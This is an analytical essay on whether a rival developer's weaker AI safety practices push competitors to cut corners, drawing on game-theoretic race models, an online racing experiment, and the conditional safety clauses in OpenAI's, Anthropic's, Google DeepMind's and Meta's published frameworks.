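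A company being both capable and careful doesn't show that safety work never sets it back, because the same things could cause both. Rich companies can afford more chips and more safety researchers. A more capable model needs more safety tests, which gives its developer more to publish. A company that is ahead can also delay a release more easily. It would be more useful to compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that skipped the safety work, but no such company exists. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but it would be an odd claim if safety work didn't set a company back.

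Amodei also thinks safety helps a company compete. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He "sometimes" sees a similar effect on customers. Abiri argues more broadly that good rules encourage innovation, citing research on environmental regulation. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

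Customers have reasons to pay for some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells its AI to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. An agency loses money or reputation if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations, so it invests in preventing such errors. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. But the developer may invest too little, because it can't collect the full value of its safety work through its fees.

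The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, where the commercial case for safety is much weaker. A travel agency gains nothing noticeable from an AI that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, and it may lose a little if the filters also block innocent questions. Recruits can put pressure on a company over dangers that customers ignore, but only if the company wants them and they have somewhere else to go. An engineer who can choose between Anthropic and OpenAI in San Francisco has some influence over both, but much less over a laboratory in Beijing that she would never consider joining.

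## What models of the race say about a rival's lower safety

A rival that gains only a few weeks by skipping tests might provoke a large response or none. Game theorists study such responses by specifying what each competitor wants and working out its best response to what the others do. Behavioural experiments are a better guide to what people actually do, but game theorists can use a model to identify the assumptions needed to conclude that one state's laxity makes the others hurry.

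### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of this kind comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

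Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, meaning how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the next one by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its AI succeeds with probability s. The follower values that success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the leader, so conceding is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower. It can overtake the leader only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ. The follower therefore concedes as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead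 of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower never overtakes the leader in this case, but the leader keeps its safety this low because the follower would overtake it at any higher level.

The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible difference in skill.

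| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In this model, less enmity between teams never makes a disaster more likely, and usually makes it less likely. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. One exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

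Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing, because a team that doesn't know how close the race is can't adjust its precautions to the competition. To reduce enmity and the number of teams, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. How much skill matters is harder to change because it depends mostly on the technology. If skipping precautions speeds teams up only a little, as may be true of many real safety measures, they have less reason to do it.

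### A rival whose law fixes its safety

Every team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its own safety level, so the model does not represent a state with unusually weak laws. The following illustration keeps the model's rules but fixes one team's safety level in advance. It is not the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

Suppose state B's law holds its company at safety level b, and state A's company then chooses its own level, with ties going to A. If A's company is 0.3 ahead in capability, it wins as long as its safety is no higher than b + 0.3. When b is 0.8, A's company can choose full safety and still win. When b falls to 0.2, it can win only at a safety level of 0.5 or lower, which raises the chance of a disaster from 0 to at least 50%. Winning at 0.5 is worth 0.5 to A's company, while conceding is worth at most 0.2, so it lowers its safety to 0.5.

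If A's company is instead 0.1 behind, it needs a safety level of b − 0.1 or lower to win. Suppose its enmity is 0.5. When b is 0.8, winning is worth 0.7 and conceding is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the company races. When b is 0.1, it can win only by taking no precautions, which makes a disaster certain, so winning is worth 0. Conceding is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the company concedes.

| B's safety | A's highest winning safety if A is 0.3 ahead | Value to A of winning, if A is 0.1 behind | Value to A of conceding, if A is 0.1 behind | What A does if it is behind |
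|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Races |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | Races |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Races |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 | Concedes |

A laxer rival therefore has no effect on a leader that is far enough ahead. Here, A's company stays fully safe as b falls from 1 to 0.7, but takes less care if b falls further. A follower also takes less care as b falls, until b drops below 0.2 and it gives up, so laxity can end a race as well as intensify it.

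The race ends, but B's company then builds an AI that has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. A's company gives up only because overtaking B would be even worse. If A's company had an enmity of 1, it would keep racing for any b above 0.1, because it would see no benefit in B's success.

### Who suffers when a careless developer fails

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is equally bad for every team. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues assume instead that a failure hurts only the unsafe company that took the risk. In their evolutionary model, companies tend to copy whichever strategy is doing better. Reaching the goal takes W rounds of development. A safe company pays a cost c in each round and moves at a speed of 1, while an unsafe company avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s.

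In a simplified version of the model that counts only the final prize, suppose the prize is worth 100 per round of work to a safe company that wins it alone. An unsafe company that works 1.5 times as fast finishes in two-thirds of the rounds, so the same prize is worth 150 per round to it, but it has a 70% chance of losing everything. Companies that finish together share the prize, and a company that comes second gets nothing.

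| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from being safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Payoff from being unsafe** | 45 | 22.5 |

A company does best by matching its rival's choice to be safe or unsafe, as the claim about laxer rivals requires, but this depends on the level of risk. If the chance of losing everything were 50%, the payoff from being unsafe would be 75 against a safe rival and 37.5 against an unsafe one, and a company would be unsafe whatever its rival did. With these payoffs, the rival's behaviour affects the company's choice only when this personal risk is above 1 − 1/(2s), or about 67% at a speed of 1.5.

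Imitation can spread carelessness even when everyone would be better off without it. When half the companies are safe and half are unsafe, the safe ones earn 25 on average and the unsafe ones about 34, so companies copy the unsafe ones. Once all of them are unsafe, they earn 22.5 on average, less than half of what they would earn if all were safe.

The result reverses if a careless company's failure leaves the prize for someone else. A safe company facing an unsafe rival would then win 70% of the time. Its average payoff would be 70, compared with about 38 if it also cut corners, so the rival's lower safety would give it a reason to wait. This could happen with an ordinary product, where one company's scandal sends its customers to another, but it is hard to imagine after a catastrophe that nobody survives.

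*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when a catastrophe would hit everyone, players will race however large it is. A developer that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous AI anyway faces the danger whether or not it races, so its decision depends only on the prize.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, makes a related assumption and derives the best formal support for the claim. In the model, each player decides how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI more powerful, but too much causes a catastrophe for everyone, and nobody knows where the limit is. The player that gives its AI the most freedom determines the risk for everyone. If there is no catastrophe, each player's chance of winning depends on how powerful its AI is compared with the others'.

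Suppose player A gives its AI a freedom of 1, player B gives its AI a freedom of 2, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to the freedom it gives. A wins a third of the time. If A also moves to 2, it wins half the time, and the risk of catastrophe doesn't change because B's choice of 2 had already determined it. Any player that is stricter than a rival can gain by loosening its restrictions, so in equilibrium all the players impose the same ones.

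The player that values winning most, which Polborn calls the most reckless, determines how strict those restrictions can be. That player could be a country with careful regulators, rather than the state with the weakest laws, if that country would accept the greatest risk to win. When a small advantage in power nearly guarantees victory, every player abandons all restrictions, even if each fears the catastrophe far more than it values the prize.

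The weak point of this reasoning is its assumption that a second careless developer adds no risk. That assumption holds for a danger like the one some Manhattan Project physicists considered, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If the laws of physics allowed this at a given temperature, one bomb that reached it would have been enough. But AI systems can fail separately, so one careful developer can still lower the total risk.

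### Leaders that slow down and followers that gamble

The leader in a race may create most of the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a steady speed g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable company is above that level, so a follower adds no risk, however fast it goes, until it catches up with the leader.

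A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single rate of disaster, the "effective hazard", and find three possibilities:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and they can't sustain a permanent slowdown at the safe pace.
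- If it is between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and slowing down are possible equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader at the safe limit would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two hazard cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which a company with a small lead has just reached the safe limit. If its rival will always race, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing on, so it races, but gains only about 1.5% by doing so. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader does better by slowing down too. Between the cutoffs, the outcome therefore depends on how the leader expects its rival to behave, while outside them the hazard matters more.

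Faster progress on safety and greater patience both favour slowing down. If the hazard above the safe level is a constant 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff to 0.8, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. But a leader already far above the safe level may keep racing, because safety research would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

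The threat of a race can also help prevent one. In the middle range, two companies can keep to the safe pace if each will race forever once the other departs from it. This works only if each company's speed depends on what the other does, because a company has no reason to hold back if its rival will be careless whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh model companies that care about profit, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

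States that are slightly behind may be the most tempted to take risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology at an unpredictable rate. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a powerful version of the technology, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster would harm both states.

When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, the trailing state uses a risky version of AI only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. When enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety to get ahead, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that case, the danger falls if the trailing state catches up, because it no longer needs to take such risks.

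This makes the effect of chip controls hard to predict. They might discourage China from racing if they leave it far behind, or make it less careful if they leave it just far enough behind to feel desperate. Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, but the model can't show which effect a lead of that size would have.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can sometimes increase the danger, because states respond by deploying versions they would otherwise have considered too risky. Publishing research on controlling AI, as the Center for American Progress proposes both countries do, could therefore have the same effect. The research could still do more good than harm, because in their model, further safety improvements always reduce the total risk once the technology is safe enough.

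### The prize and the number of competitors

A laboratory that expects to earn a lot from second place has less reason to copy a careless rival. In Gan's model, each laboratory has a stake that it keeps unless someone causes a catastrophe, plus a chance at a prize for leading the industry. His main scenario has three laboratories, and arriving a year earlier multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. He assumes that full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

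Gan calculates how much a month's delay must cut the cumulative hazard before a laboratory accepts it. If the three laboratories decided together, they would accept a cut of 0.25 percentage points, just enough to compensate them for receiving their money later. A laboratory deciding alone counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which raises the required cut to 0.75 points. Fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points. A racing laboratory therefore rejects any delay that cuts the hazard by less than about 8.3 points a month, 33 times the group's threshold. In the scenario, a rule binding all three would lengthen development from 18 months to 69.

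In the model, a rival's arrival date affects a laboratory's best response, but the danger the rival poses does not, because that danger lowers the laboratory's chance of survival by the same proportion whatever the laboratory does. A rival that skipped tests without arriving any sooner would therefore make the world more dangerous but give nobody a reason to speed up.

If the rival does arrive sooner, Gan's laboratories don't always respond by hurrying. Their chance of winning falls, which has two opposing effects. They have less to lose from a catastrophe, so they become more willing to take risks. But with more than two competitors, a laboratory whose chances have fallen also gains less from each extra month of speed. The first effect is larger, and a faster rival speeds the others up, when

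Π/B > N(N − 2),

where Π is the prize, B is the stake a laboratory keeps even if it loses, and N is the number of laboratories. This holds for small changes among laboratories that start out level.

With two laboratories, the right-hand side is zero, so any prize is enough. The prize must be more than three times the stake with three laboratories, eight times with four, and 15 times with five. A faster rival should therefore speed up the other side if AI is a contest between one American project and one Chinese project, but the response should be weaker, or even a slowdown, if there are five companies that can all earn good profits.

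In the three-laboratory scenario, the prize is exactly three times the stake, so a small slowdown by one laboratory has no effect on the others. But if one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their computing power devoted to such research from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The same restraint by all three would lower the risk to 6%, so one laboratory acting alone achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would.

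The laboratories in Gan's model also react to safety in ways that are hard to predict, and can race faster whether it is strengthened or weakened. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, they use the extra protection to race faster, and the risk falls only to about 54%. They also race harder when he makes safety research a quarter less productive than in the main scenario.

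*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. With enough competitors, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

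According to UChicago News, the model also predicts that competitors will slow down if one company credibly commits to spending more on safety. By the same reasoning, a company that breaks such a commitment can plausibly make its competitors less careful.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer or more dangerous depending on the size of the market. When there are only a few companies, extra resources may improve safety because each company can increase both speed and caution. This is a reason to doubt that limiting computing power always helps. It isn't direct evidence about chip controls on China, because those controls restrict only some competitors.

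The models differ on how the number of competitors affects the danger. In Polborn's own model, two players are the worst case when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, because each extra player makes it less likely that one player's small advantage will decide the contest. In Gan's model, laboratories race harder as their number grows if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, each may slow down while the total risk still rises. Persuading one more company to leave the race could therefore help or hurt, depending on how much danger it was adding.

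The RAND Corporation's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline approach and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country develops AGI, and the other benefits by adopting it later. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived danger of hurrying, both countries are likely to hurry. If the perceived danger is greater, they may still hurry, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Because the two countries are identical, the model can't show what happens when one has weaker rules. It suggests that changing what both governments believe about the dangers could matter more than changing either one's laws.

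*Against racing to AGI* argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. It says that the dangers make racing a poor choice for a self-interested country, and that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too.

### What competitors can see

Companies and governments act on what they can observe about each other. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities. Real developers can't be that ignorant, because they publish test scores and release models that anyone can compare.

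*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states compete less when they learn their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. Overall, the race is less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a tiny lead is enough to win. That exception would apply to a government that believed the first AGI would decide everything.

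Hidden progress makes it harder to agree to slow down. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival sees a company's new capabilities only after a delay, when the company deploys them. A company that breaks an agreement can build a lead before its rival finds out. When the danger is low, the companies race however short the delay is. When the danger is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace however long the delay is. In most of the range between, they can keep to it only if the delay is short enough. Developers that use powerful models internally for months before releasing them create this kind of delay.

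All three models concern information about capability, but the argument about laxer rivals is mostly about safety practice, which is harder to see. In the illustration with A and B, suppose B's company has a safety level of 0.8, but A's company is 0.3 ahead and wrongly believes B's level is 0.2. A's company cuts its own safety from 1 to 0.5, creating a 50% risk of disaster to win a race it would have won with full precautions. Outside inspectors could prevent this if they had access to B's company and A believed them, but publishing B's scores on capability tests wouldn't help.

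### When a rule for one developer makes another less careful

Stricter rules for one company can also reduce another's effort. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose AI developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for a particular use, such as medicine. The two share revenue that depends on the quality of the final product, which in the simplest version of the model means its safety. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist then adds to it.

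Suppose each unit of safety brings in 2 units of revenue, which the companies share equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the final safety level is 1. The developer earns 1 and spends 0.25, for a profit of 0.75.

Now suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.9. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.9. The developer earns 0.9 and spends nothing, so its profit rises. The specialist still makes a small profit of 0.09, so it stays in business. The law reduces the final safety level from 1 to 0.9 because the developer can rely on the specialist to provide the safety. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen requirements for both companies avoid this problem and can leave both better off.

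These companies are partners rather than rivals, so the model doesn't show how an American laboratory would respond to a Chinese one. It is more relevant to trade between countries with different rules. If state A regulated only the companies that adapt AI models, a foreign developer that shared their revenue might leave the safety work to them. The effect would be weaker for an open-weight model that A's companies download for free, since its developer wouldn't share their revenue.

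### Which assumptions decide the direction of the effect

Four assumptions largely determine whether models predict that a rival's lower safety will speed up a race between AI developers. The table shows when each assumption leads to a faster or less careful response and when it doesn't.

| Assumption | Laxity makes others hurry or take less care if | Others ignore it, slow down or give up if |
|---|---|---|
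| **Size of the lead** | The rival can save enough time to overtake the leader, or the follower can still win at a risk it will accept | The lead is larger than the time saved, or catching up would make disaster almost certain |
| **Who suffers from a disaster** | Everyone does, and one developer's restraint hardly changes the risk | The careless developer suffers alone and leaves the prize to others, or the leader's own speed creates most of the risk |
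| **Value of winning** | A small lead brings a prize much larger than what the losers keep | Several developers can do well, or the extra speed is unlikely to change who wins |
| **What each side can observe** | Developers see that the race is close, wrongly think a rival is careless, or can't detect cheating in time | They can see that the rival is far behind or as careful as they are |

The lead is the easiest of these to estimate for the United States and China. It is an estimated three to eight months, so the leader could accept a delay of a few weeks and stay ahead, unless the delay recurred with every generation of models. An American developer that is two weeks ahead of another American company can afford far less delay, so under the same assumptions it would respond more strongly to a careless competitor at home than to one in China.

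The value of winning is much harder to estimate, and beliefs about it differ widely. These models most often predict that carelessness will spread when a government expects the first AGI to bring lasting control over its rivals. A government that expects several countries to build similar systems within a year of each other has much less reason to copy a careless rival, even if the two governments agree on how far ahead the United States is and how lax China's rules are.

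## Whether people and companies loosen safeguards when rivals do

In race models, competitors work out and choose their best response. Real people may misjudge the odds, copy a rival out of habit or refuse a risk that would benefit them. Experiments can show what people do when they see a rival take risks. The best evidence about the companies is what they have written and done. OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained in published safety policies how a less careful competitor might change their own precautions.

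### An experiment with paired races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played companies racing to develop a technology. Each person had one opponent. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each extra round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied shared the prize.

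Unsafe moves also raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could have a setback. Choosing unsafe development in every round carried a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a player who made three unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 30% risk.

These rules make a tiny lead very valuable. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who are always safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one makes a single unsafe move, that player wins with only a 10% risk of a setback and averages about 99 points, while the other earns 8.6. If the other also makes one unsafe move, in a different round, they tie again and average 54 points each. Copying the rival is far better than staying safe, though both players end up slightly worse off than if neither had taken a risk.

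Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was no significant difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves, and it didn't. The paper is inconsistent about the 10% group, which they added later. A figure caption says its members played unsafe less often than the others, but the regression estimates suggest they did so more often.

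The researchers then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for patterns they hadn't predicted. The clearest was that people were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. The odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607), so a player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. This estimate applies to players who had just played safe and were roughly level with their opponent. In the model the researchers had registered beforehand, the effect was smaller, at about 1.3 times the odds, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

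The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut their odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe move.

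Some people seem to copy a rival's risk-taking when they can see it and a small lead wins a large prize. This is only an association, because each move depended on both players' earlier moves. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition itself makes people less careful.

An AI race differs from the game in several ways. The players weren't developers, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. Race models suggest that copying can be more tempting when everyone would suffer from a disaster, but this experiment didn't test that. Both players also had the same rules, so neither had to respond to a rival whose government allowed it to do more. And each player could see the other's last move and accumulated risk, whereas an American developer can see when DeepSeek releases a model but often can't tell which tests DeepSeek skipped.

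### OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out what the company will do when a model becomes dangerously capable at biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI itself. Its two thresholds are "High", for a model that significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and "Critical", for one that creates a new kind of danger.

The framework also considers what happens if a competitor develops or releases a model above one of these thresholds without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of danger, provided that it:

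- rigorously confirms what the competitor has done;
- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- remains more protective than the competitor and shares information to support this claim.

The reasoning depends on marginal risk, the extra risk one developer adds to what others have already created. If anyone can get help with a pathogen from a competitor's model, a second model that gives the same help may add little danger.

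Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a careless competitor's stop 40%. The clause would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stopped just over 40%, but no further. If Google and Anthropic adopted the same clause, all three could end up close to the careless competitor's level, but none could go below it, so the clause prevents an endless race to the bottom. Each company would also judge only whether its own change added much risk, and several small increases could add up to a large one.

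Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the standard for safeguards at the High threshold "super vague". Without a clearer standard, outsiders could not easily check the clause's conditions, including whether OpenAI was still more protective than a competitor.

A careless competitor could influence OpenAI's decisions about safeguards even without the clause. The company's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other developers' models whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that a competitor's model affected such a decision.

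The clause allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards, but that doesn't mean it has. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Shorter reviews would count as taking less care, but they alone don't show that a competitor's lax standards were the reason.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

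Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't build them in time. The new version drops that promise and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

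Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hadn't happened yet. It changed its promises because it expected competitors to be careless at some point, and didn't claim to be responding to any particular competitor.

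An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress in a way that seems likely to speed it up further. The table lists the commitments and the case they don't cover, as of version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

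| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to build one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
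| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless | No specific commitment | Only if Anthropic chooses to |

The last row is the situation people worry about with a laxer rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but that is much weaker than promising to pause.

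Anthropic's commitments to delay would be hard to trigger. OpenAI is too close behind for Anthropic to be sure of a long lead, and the commitment to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them. If six developers each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, all six would do so only 26% of the time. One careless company, American or Chinese, would release Anthropic from this commitment.

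According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's 2023 policy already let it loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to cover any developer that reached one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

Williams and Freund, in an analysis published with the research group GovAI, point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards, which the company could weaken if competitors were careless. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker commitments and strengthens them if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often, because the weaker commitments then apply by default.

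The rewrite kept every safeguard that Anthropic was already using, and the company still promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters on dangerous requests. Some future precautions, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also added a public list of nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

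### Similar conditions at other developers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry. It warned that whether the company adopted them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is less specific than OpenAI's clause, because it doesn't require Google to confirm what a competitor has done or to stay more careful than that competitor.

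Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, had no separate clause of this kind, but competitors could still affect Meta's decisions. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already made the attack possible, Meta's model might not count as uniquely enabling it, even though it was just as capable.

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy similarly compares each new model with the best models that others have released. Such relative standards have therefore appeared in both countries, both at companies that publish their weights and at companies that don't. The Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that four of the five American companies it graded had weakened earlier promises to pause. This makes it hard to attribute the trend to one unusual company, though it doesn't show that the companies were responding to one another.

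Companies have copied stricter practices too. Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies had done so by early 2026. OpenAI confirms part of this account in its framework, where it writes that two of its internal safety reports parallel Anthropic's and that it based its criteria for choosing which dangers to track partly on Meta's. Publishing a framework is a small burden compared with pausing a model, so companies may readily copy a rival's paperwork but still refuse to pause when a rival does.

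### Objections and the companies' defence

Williams and Freund argue that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise would have brought public criticism and perhaps intervention by regulators. Anthropic would attract much less attention if it admitted to a serious danger in a risk report but defended releasing the model. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore credible warning to competitors and governments.

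They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing new reports as Anthropic does. This race to the bottom in promises could begin even if every developer's safeguards were still equally strong. Some people have also lost trust in Anthropic because they thought the old promise was binding.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewritten policy posted the day it came out, replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. That is accurate but doesn't fully answer the complaint, because Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise to pause was binding.

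A stronger defence is that the old policy discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold would force Anthropic to pause, its staff had a reason to find that the model hadn't crossed it. Williams and Freund say that a company that can't build the required safeguards in time can pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

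However, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's reasoning also implies that it should push harder for regulation. If no company can be careful alone without falling behind, only a rule that binds its rivals can solve the problem. Amodei has pushed much harder for regulation since February, calling for mandatory testing and speed limits. Williams and Freund also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models. Waiting for board approval might delay a release by a few days, but that wouldn't be long enough for the company to fall behind.

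California's SB 53 now limits how easily a large developer can loosen its safeguards, because it requires the developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. But Anthropic keeps its legal compliance document separate from its voluntary safety policy, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate one in May. A company can therefore weaken a voluntary policy without necessarily breaking the law.

### Whether China was the cause

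Neither company blamed China for these changes. OpenAI's clause applies to "another frontier AI developer" in any country. In its February announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: it couldn't tell from tests whether models had crossed its danger thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for more advanced models would be very hard for one company to build alone. The announcement doesn't mention China, though Anthropic complains in it that governments have begun to put competitiveness ahead of safety.

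Judging by the timing, China is a little more likely to have influenced OpenAI than Anthropic. OpenAI published its clause three months after DeepSeek released R1, so it plausibly had DeepSeek in mind, though it also had American competitors to worry about. Anthropic first wrote an exception for reckless developers in September 2023, when Chinese models threatened its position much less.

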